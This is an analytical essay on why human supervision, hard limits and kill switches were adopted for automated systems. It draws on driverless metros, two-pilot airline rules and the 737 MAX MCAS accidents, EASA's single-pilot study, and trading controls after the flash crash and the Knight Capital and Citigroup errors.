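Rio Tinto had a nearly free choice. Manufacturers sold trucks with and without the automatic system, Australian law allowed both, and a rail regulator approved the driverless trains in 2018. Cities ordering new metros have also been able to choose either version since the 1980s, subject to safety approval. Their choice was political as well as commercial, and passengers had little direct say in it. Cities had less freedom to convert existing lines where unions could block or delay the work.

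A closed site seems to have mattered most. Nearly all unattended metro track is underground or elevated. The Tyne and Wear Metro runs mostly at ground level, with level crossings, daily trespassing and a section of track shared with main-line trains. Powell and colleagues found that the metro could gain from unattended running but was not a promising candidate, because separating it from people and other traffic would cost too much.

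High wages explain automation in the Pilbara better than they explain it elsewhere. China has the longest network of automated metros despite lower wages. It built most of its metro lines recently and could include automation equipment from the start. Its government has also promoted automation in coal mines since 2020, so some mines there may be automating more because of policy than to cut costs.

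A single owner makes automation easier, but cities have managed without one. Rio Tinto controls its mines, railway and ports, and RATP designed, financed and operated the line 1 project itself, which avoided disputes between builder and operator. On many new metros, a public authority, several contractors and a separate operator have divided the work.

A preference for autonomy for its own sake would not explain why trains went driverless in tunnels long before they did on open railways, or why buyers kept paying for control rooms. Some buyers may still have had that preference. RATP Dev lists an image of modernity among the attractions of a driverless system for a city.

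## Pilot authority and the second pilot, 1981 to 2026

An airliner, unlike a metro train, cannot stop until it lands, and the law puts one person on board in charge of the flight. The law also requires airlines to carry a second pilot, and since airlines stopped carrying flight engineers, the two pilots have usually been the whole cockpit crew.

### The captain's legal authority

In the United States, federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command, normally the captain, directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, although the FAA can ask for a written explanation. The regulation establishes which person decides, but it does not require the manufacturer to build controls that do whatever the captain wants.

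A separate rule requires American airlines to fly large aircraft with at least two pilots. In Europe, commercial flights need two pilots on every turbojet and on any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, as Rutten, Zon and Roelen explain in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). Some smaller turboprops may fly with one pilot.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists small jets that European regulators have certified for one pilot, including the HondaJet and several Cessna Citations. A private owner can fly one of these jets alone, but a European charter company selling flights on the same model needs a second pilot.

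Rutten and colleagues say one of the main reasons for the stricter rule on large aircraft is that a crash can kill ten to a hundred times as many people. Repealing the rule would not by itself let an airline fly an Airbus A350 with one pilot. The manufacturer would still have to show that one person could navigate, communicate, avoid other aircraft and manage the systems safely in every phase of flight.

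### What the controls let a pilot do

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's sidestick sends an electrical signal to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers' envelope protection prevents the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising its nose far enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the sidestick.

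The bank limit follows from the strength of the aircraft. In a level turn, the wings have to produce more lift than the aircraft weighs, by a ratio of

n = 1 / cos φ

where φ is the angle of bank. At 35 degrees the ratio is 1.22. At 67 degrees it is 2.56, about the 2.5 g that certification rules require an airliner to withstand.

Boeing let pilots override its flight protections. On the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, the control wheel pushes back once the bank passes 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further. On the older 737, the control column shakes and becomes heavier near a stall, but the pilot can still pull it back.

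With Airbus's approach, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest climb available without stalling. The argument for Boeing's approach is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. Its crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but saved nearly everyone on board from serious injury. A 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery, but a limit on bank angle would probably have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

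Envelope protection also depends on working sensors. In 2009 ice blocked the speed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without stall protection. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the crew never identified the stall.

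### What airlines were buying

Airlines seldom publish all their reasons for an order, but those they do give are mostly about money. easyJet flew only Boeing 737s until it ordered 120 Airbus A319s in 2002, after the two manufacturers competed on price. In 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus and 200 Boeing narrow-body aircraft at the same time, citing fuel savings and $13 billion of financing from the manufacturers. An airline with a firm view on whether pilots should be able to override the computers would be unlikely to split its order this way.

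Southwest Airlines stayed with the 737 largely because a single type let any of its pilots fly any of its aircraft. Airbus offers a similar benefit because its fly-by-wire models handle alike, so a pilot needs less training to move from one to another. Some airlines may therefore have preferred fly-by-wire without caring about the limits it puts on pilots. Price, range, delivery dates and the existing fleet explain airlines' orders better than pilot authority does, though pilots' preferences may have decided a few orders where the choice was close.

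### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was high, the engine casings produced extra lift, and the control column became lighter to pull than certification rules allow. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

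MCAS relied on a vane on the side of the nose that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that vane showed too high an angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch if the vane still showed a high angle.

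With a faulty vane, the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 1.5. After three cycles the stabiliser is 3 degrees further nose-down than at the start, and the pilot has to pull the column much harder to stay level. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped automatic trim, but Boeing had disabled that for MCAS. Pilots could still cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches and turn it with a hand wheel.

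Most of them did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted when it settled a criminal charge in 2021 that two of its employees had misled the FAA about the system. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short. Congressional investigators found that it had promised Southwest $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

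On October 28, 2018, a faulty vane set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But they did not fully report what had happened, and the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same fault. The new captain reversed MCAS more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, who trimmed back too little. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

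Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one vane, the missing information about MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement vane, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing had expected a crew to recognise a runaway stabiliser and begin the right response within about four seconds. Its tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a bad vane sets off, including a shaking control column and disagreeing speed readings.

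Before an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, pilots had been told to use the cut-off switches. The crew did so but could not turn the hand wheel because the aircraft was flying too fast. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The American accident board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff thrust.

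In both accidents, two pilots were at the controls and the captain had full legal authority. The first crew did not know what was causing the problem, and a second supervisor is of limited use if neither supervisor knows how the machine can fail. The second crew had a procedure but very little time to make it work.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had limited what MCAS could do. The new software compares readings from the two vanes and shuts MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle rises, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. Airlines had kept buying the MAX while it was grounded. Three months after the second crash, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 of them.

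Boeing's 2021 settlement set aside $1.77 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the families of the dead. Some families also won separate settlements, so Boeing paid more than these sums.

### One pilot awake in cruise

On very long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so they can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed carrying only two, with one flying alone during cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It treats flying with a single pilot from takeoff to landing as a separate, later step.

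Airbus and Dassault took the idea of smaller crews to EASA in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus expected to have the technology ready on some aircraft by 2025 and worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, a plan for long flights. Lufthansa ran trials too, but had no plans to adopt the practice.

EASA commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, which reported in June 2025. The subject was sensitive enough that EASA kept the researchers away from public events, according to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025). The researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, airlines and pilots' unions in private.

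In the larger of two simulator experiments, nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*) gave each crew a passenger with a worsening medical condition on one flight and a double hydraulic failure on another. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" and came back about two minutes after the co-pilot called him. To allow for grogginess, he was not supposed to act or help with decisions for the first 15 minutes after the call.

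Most co-pilots coped with the medical case, and their median rating for mental workload while in charge was 3 out of 10. The hydraulic failure was harder, and three of the nine rated their workload between 8 and 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because of the alarm.

In eight of the 18 runs, the co-pilot decided where to divert without waiting for the captain to be ready, and four of those decisions changed once the captain was back. One co-pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. A captain in another crew made the same mistake after returning, so the error was not limited to pilots flying alone. Most captains also broke the 15-minute rule, five in the medical case and six in the hydraulic case.

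No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present from the start, so the experiment could not show how much worse one pilot performed than two. The captains had not been asleep either, and some had waited in the simulator building's coffee bar. Rutten and colleagues presented the work as a search for hazards and said the sample was too small for statistics.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, that did let pilots sleep. The researchers wanted ten crews but could recruit only five. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m., and at 6:30 a.m. one pilot in each crew settled down to sleep in the cockpit with electrodes on his face.

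An airport closure cut the rest short after 67 minutes for three crews, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews rested for the full two and a half hours and faced the same fire about 40 minutes after the rest ended. Both groups dealt with it equally fast, but with three crews against two, only a very large difference would have been visible. One of the three pilots woken early thought he was unfit to act, and his captain had to manage alone. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off at the controls.

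The researchers also identified problems largely unrelated to workload. In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have perhaps 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average and the solo period could last two and a half hours.

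EASA concluded that equal safety with today's two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It did not conclude that flying with one pilot at the controls is unsafe. The researchers could not test whether the equipment meant to replace the second pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details of it.

The economic analysis is harder to accept because it left out the main reason an airline would want to adopt the idea. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and found almost no offsetting savings. But they assumed regulators would leave the limits on pilots' working hours unchanged, even though they described the idea's purpose as flying long routes with fewer pilots. If two pilots could legally do a flight that now needs three, the airline would cut its pilot hours on that route by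 a third.

Pilots' unions thought single-pilot flying would be profitable. The European Cockpit Association argued that the industry wanted fewer pilots and longer duty hours "at zero cost". After the study came out, the association said the idea had stalled for now, according to FLYER. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the pilots called the result a validation of their concerns but "not a final verdict". Manufacturers argue that better automation, together with new procedures and training, could make up for the missing pilot. The study did not refute this argument, because it used the current cockpit as its reference.

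Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, called the report a change of heart by EASA, while the agency said it had expected the result. EASA's rulemaking now focuses on adding new equipment to cockpits that still have two pilots. The agency may reconsider smaller crews if a "smart cockpit" that monitors the pilots' alertness proves useful in them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that companies demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne in September 2026, as EASA moved towards specific requirements for them.

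### Where one pilot is legal

Smaller aircraft show more clearly what buyers do when no rule requires two pilots. American law lets one pilot fly a small cargo turboprop such as the Cessna Caravan, and the contractors that carry parcels for FedEx in Caravans generally use only one. These flights have no passengers who might object to a single pilot, and a second would add a large cost for a small load.

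Passengers sometimes pay for the second pilot anyway. PlaneSense, an American company that sells shares in aircraft, puts two pilots on every flight of its Pilatus PC-12s, although regulators certified the PC-12 to fly with one. Insurers can also favour a second pilot, but PlaneSense advertises its two-pilot crews, so it presumably thinks customers value them. Its customers are rich and may not be typical.

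Owners who fly their own aircraft have often wanted to do so without a second pilot. The older Cessna Citation 500-series jets need two pilots under their certificates, but for about 40 years the FAA granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. On September 28, 2026, the agency announced that it would stop granting these exemptions. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) puts the number of affected aircraft at roughly 1,250, though not all of their owners flew alone.

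The FAA had found falsified records and training that broke the conditions of the exemptions. It also estimated that these jets had about twice the accident rate of other small Citations when both were flown by one pilot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*. Because neither group had a co-pilot, the comparison is better evidence about the aircraft and the training than about the value of a co-pilot.

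Figures on pilot incapacitation are better evidence. Rutten and colleagues cite American data from 1980 to 1989 in which 32 pilots on charter and similar flights became incapacitated and 32 people died, all on single-pilot flights. Airlines had 51 cases on scheduled flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Accident records may miss charter pilots who recovered in time, but a second pilot clearly helps when the first is incapacitated.

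A machine can now do part of that job. The FAA certified Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland, for a small turboprop in 2020. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate automatically if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport based on weather, remaining fuel and runway length, alerts air traffic control, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver. The operator said both pilots were conscious and chose to let the system land the plane.

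Sales of Autoland are weak evidence of demand, because manufacturers usually include it in a package with other equipment or make it standard on a model. They also do not show whether owners would give up the pilot. Autoland is for emergencies only, the law still requires a pilot, and in many of these aircraft the owner is the pilot and enjoys flying.

Aircraft with nobody on board have found buyers mainly for small loads. Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in 2016. Its drones follow planned routes and release a parachute in an emergency, while staff on the ground watch the fleet, much as controllers watch driverless mine trucks. Larger cargo aircraft are at an earlier stage. In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody on board, but a remote pilot supervised the flight, which was a test and not a commercial service.

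### How much of the second pilot is mandate

The two-pilot rule leaves airlines no choice, so only evidence from outside the rule can show what they would prefer. That evidence suggests their preference depends on the phase of flight.

The rule is probably the main reason a second pilot stays at the controls during long cruises. Manufacturers asked regulators to relax it, and at least one large airline worked on a plan to use the change. If a relief pilot costs $300 an hour, that adds $12 to each ticket on a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers. Many passengers might pay that if asked, but they rarely know how many pilots are awake.

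More of the demand for a second pilot is probably real during takeoff and landing, since airlines want to protect their reputation and limit their liability. Even the manufacturers' first proposal keeps both pilots at the controls for those phases, when there is the least time to react if one falls ill.

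## Automated trading and kill switches, 1987 to 2026

A trading program can send an exchange a thousand orders in a second, so a firm that required a person to approve each one would be too slow to compete. Trading firms gave up this kind of approval early, and most of the later debate was about what should stop a program that had gone wrong.

### Why nobody approves each order

Thomas Peterffy, a New York trader who later founded Interactive Brokers, connected a computer to a Nasdaq terminal in 1987 to trade by itself. By his account, Nasdaq objected that its rules required traders to type their orders on the terminal's keyboard. His engineers then built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys. It complied with the rule, although nobody was approving the orders.

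Speed matters because exchanges generally fill the first order to arrive at a given price. Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 when news makes them worth $20.05. The first buyer to reach the exchange makes $50, unless the firm withdraws its offer in time. A program that waits a second for somebody to click "approve" loses every such race to one that reacts in a millisecond. The firm making the offer has the same problem, since it loses $50 whenever somebody approves the withdrawal too late.

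An automatic check is much faster than a person's approval. A filter that rejects orders above a certain size might take 50 microseconds, so it could run 20,000 times in the second a person needs to click. Competition on speed therefore ruled out human approval of each order in fast trading, but it did not rule out hard limits. A pension fund that buys shares over several weeks can still have an employee approve each purchase.

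### Halting the whole market

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors sold stock-index futures (contracts that track the whole market) as prices fell, to limit their losses. Computers calculated how much to sell, though people still placed many of the orders. The combined sales pushed prices down further, and the strategy then required more selling.

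A presidential commission recommended coordinated trading halts, or circuit breakers, and the exchanges adopted them in 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two hours. This was a kill switch for the whole market, and nobody had to decide whether the selling was justified to trigger it.

The limits became outdated as the market rose. In 1988 the lower limit, a fall of 250 points, was about 12 percent of the Dow. By October 1997, when the limits first halted trading, the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, which was about 4.5 percent. They then switched to percentages. Since 2013, American stock trading has stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Falls of 7 percent halted trading on four days in March 2020.

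Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders will rush to sell before a halt locks them in. China's experience in January 2016 supports them. The country's new system paused trading when the market fell 5 percent and closed the market at 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the system. The two thresholds were unusually close together, so China's experience is weaker evidence against American circuit breakers.

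### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow lost nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, jointly investigated. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traced the fall to a large automated sale on a day when investors were already nervous about European debt.

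On May 6, a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts their value at $4.1 billion. The company set the algorithm to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. For that earlier sale, it had set the algorithm to take price and time into account, and people had done some of the trading. The first 75,000 contracts of the earlier sale took five hours to sell. The 75,000 sold on May 6 took about 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

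The company could legally have used either method, so it had a nearly free choice, and on May 6 it chose the one with fewer limits. Faster selling probably looked attractive in a falling market.

The algorithm set its selling rate by trading volume, which served as a measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought the first contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by trading among themselves, the algorithm would sell 18,000, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

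The fund was not the only large seller. By about 2:45 p.m. it had sold some 35,000 contracts, according to passages of the official findings that Mother Jones (2010) reproduced. All "fundamental" sellers, meaning those investing or hedging rather than trading in and out, had sold more than 80,000 net, while fundamental buyers had bought only about 50,000.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, had an automatic pause for sudden price moves. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange, said that sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 points, or just over 1 percent, in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 points to 6.5, which triggered the pause. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. Nobody watching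 a screen could have recognised the problem and stopped the market that quickly.

CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. The exchange had a reason to praise its own equipment, but slides from a regulators' meeting (SEC, 2010) also date the rebound from the pause. The timing of the fund's selling points to the pause too, since FOW reports that the fund's algorithm went on selling until 2:51 while the price rose. Still, we cannot rule out from one episode that prices were about to recover anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if real news were driving the market.

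Share prices kept falling after futures trading had paused. In a letter to regulators, CME Group pointed out that the stock markets had no equivalent pause. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the Dow fell only about 9 percent, and the trigger was then 10 percent. Some shares traded at a penny because the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholders that trading firms had set far from the real price and never expected anyone to use.

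The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares, but other exchanges kept trading them, so orders could move elsewhere. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said these differences between exchanges had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Limiting trading in a share everywhere required a common rule for all exchanges.

### Price bands for single stocks

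The SEC approved the first rule common to all exchanges in June 2010. If a large company's share price moved 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange paused trading in that stock for five minutes. Its weakness was that a trade at a bad price had to happen before the pause could begin.

Price bands, which replaced these pauses from April 2013, stop such a trade from happening. Exchanges take the average price P over the previous five minutes and allow trades only between

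P × (1 − b) and P × (1 + b)

where b is 5 percent for most large companies during most of the day. If the average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If sellers are still offering shares at $38 after 15 seconds and nobody has bought them all, trading pauses for five minutes.

Bands can also block useful trades. On August 24, 2015, they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The prices of some funds had fallen well below the value of their holdings. Traders would normally have bought these funds and pushed the prices back up, but the pauses made this harder. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

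### The market access rule

The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it on November 3. Brokers had to follow most of it from July 2011. The part on capital limits took effect in November 2011, according to FindKnowDo's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2011). Knight Capital's failure, the one people most often cite as the reason for such limits, came on August 1, 2012, so it cannot explain why the rule exists.

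The rule dealt with "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reached a stock exchange without passing through any of the broker's checks. Only member firms could send orders directly to an exchange, but some let customers trade under the firm's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until later.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) worked out what a faulty algorithm could do. If it sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, the total would be

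1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Smaller failures had already occurred. In September 2008, erroneous orders from one firm briefly sent Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent, and the exchange had to cancel trades.

The rule, 15c3-5, requires a broker to check every order automatically before it reaches the exchange. The checks must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes or duplicates. They must count orders sent, not just completed trades, because a program can send many orders before the first results come back. The broker's surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, but nobody has to approve an order.

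Brokers set the limits themselves, and a badly divided limit can block legitimate business. The SEC gave the example of a customer with $1 million of credit across five exchanges. If the broker enforces this as a $200,000 limit at each exchange, the customer cannot use $300,000 at one of them, even with nothing outstanding at the other four.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in American shares. Its router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

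Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anything activated it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would activate the new function instead. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

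At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight started sending e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order.

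Senior employees at Knight saw large positions building up at the opening. Someone had to watch their main risk monitor because it generated no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so only a person who already knew a limit could see that Knight had passed it, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account that held positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from.

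Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $12 million every 70 seconds during the failure. Outside investors put in $400 million within days to keep it in business, and it merged with a rival the following year. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, according to SEC (2013).

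### How quickly a limit would have acted

The 45 minutes contain 2,700 seconds, so the average rates were

4,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 1,480 executions a second

($3.50 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 ≈ $2.46 million a second

The account where the shares were collecting had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At an even rate of growth, the positions would have passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds. They probably grew more slowly at first, because the other seven servers joined in later, but even at a tenth of the average rate they would have passed it in about eight seconds. At the average rate, the position would have reached about $148 million by the time someone had spent one minute working out what the monitor showed.

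A limit for the whole firm would have had to be higher, since a broker with a tenth of the market needs room for ordinary business. At the average rate at which Knight's position grew, a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 81 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $14 million. The SEC's suggested check, which compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, could have acted sooner.

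False alarms are the main argument against setting such limits tightly. A mistaken stop at Knight would have cut off other brokers' customers in the middle of the trading day and left some orders half finished. But this disruption would have been small compared with the possible loss, because a router, unlike an aircraft's flight controls, can be switched off without causing a disaster.

Knight did use automatic shutdown elsewhere. In its October 2013 order, the SEC noted that certain strategies in one Knight trading group stopped automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The order does not establish whether they already did so on the day of the failure. If they did, Knight knew how to build a hard limit and thought one worth having for those strategies, but not for the router. Managers expect losses from a trading group because it takes risks on purpose, whereas a router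 only passes on orders, and Knight's reviews had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

This suggests that firms put voluntary limits where they already expect trouble. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a disaster drill. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

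The mandate did not make up for this. Knight's compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the market access rule, after a review that largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Exchanges were already enforcing the rule. Nasdaq settled a case against the broker Jefferies in December 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC brought its first case only after Knight's loss.

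### Kill switches after Knight

In October 2012 the SEC brought exchanges and trading firms together to discuss, among other things, kill switches run by the exchanges. These switches block a firm's new orders, and usually cancel its waiting ones, once its trading passes a threshold, even if the firm's own controls have failed. Several exchanges introduced them over the next few years but mostly let each firm decide whether to use the switch and what threshold to set.

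An exchange can see only the trading on its own system. If a faulty program spreads its orders evenly over ten exchanges, each with a threshold of $50 million, the firm can build up $500 million before all ten have stopped it. In 2010 some brokers asked the SEC to make exchanges responsible for certain checks, but the SEC kept the responsibility with brokers, who can add up a customer's orders across exchanges.

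The European Union went further than the United States. Since January 2018, firms there that trade by algorithm have had to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately at every exchange they use, and the exchanges must have a kill function too. Firms must also have staff monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds of a problem. European law therefore requires supervised automation in addition to hard limits. Knight would have added about $12 million to its positions in those five seconds, and the staff would still have had to decide what to do.

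In the United States, the CFTC proposed detailed rules for futures trading, called Regulation AT, in November 2015. They would have required automatic checks on orders and a way to cancel them all at once, and would have let the government inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected especially to the inspections, since the code contains their strategies. The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016, but withdrew it in 2020 and adopted three general principles for exchanges instead.

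Opponents of Regulation AT argued that firms and exchanges already had most of the controls it would have required. They had an interest in saying so, but CME's pause in 2010 shows they were at least partly right. The dispute was mainly about who should specify the limits and who could see the code, so the rule's failure is poor evidence that futures traders wanted to operate without limits.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

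On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it, but the bank had no rule to reject the whole basket.

For the rest, the software asked the trader to confirm. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. This was a form of step approval, but people may treat a long list of warnings as a routine obstacle.

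An algorithm then began selling the remaining $189 billion, which it was meant to spread over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. Several European share indexes had dropped sharply by then. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and in 2024 British regulators fined it £61.6 million.

The same trader who had dismissed the warnings was able to stop the sale because the algorithm was slow. After 15 minutes, less than 1 percent of the order had gone through. Knight's router had no comparable limit on its speed. Human supervision is much more useful when a hard limit on speed gives the supervisor time to act.

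### Who chose the limits

Most brokers seem to have adopted some limits before the law required them. In 2010 the SEC believed that a majority of brokers with market access already checked orders automatically, and that many would need only small changes to comply with its rule. Exchange rules and guidance already encouraged risk controls, however, so these earlier decisions were not entirely voluntary. The SEC estimated the rule's initial cost at $114.4 million for 1,375 brokers, or about $83,000 each. Some firms expected it to cost them between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year.

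Trading volume suggests a different answer than the number of firms does. Naked access accounted for an estimated 38 percent of American share volume, although a letter from Lime Brokerage, a firm that served fast traders, gave a range of 10 to 38 percent. Some customers with naked access assured their brokers that they had their own controls, so some of this trading did have limits. But customers' willingness to bypass their brokers' checks is good evidence that they valued speed. One commenter told the SEC that the delay added by such checks would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless.

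Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC worried that competition would force them to offer it anyway, since customers who wanted the fastest connection could go to a rival. A broker might have preferred that every broker use limits, but still have dropped its own to keep customers. A mandate solves that problem because it slows every broker's customers.

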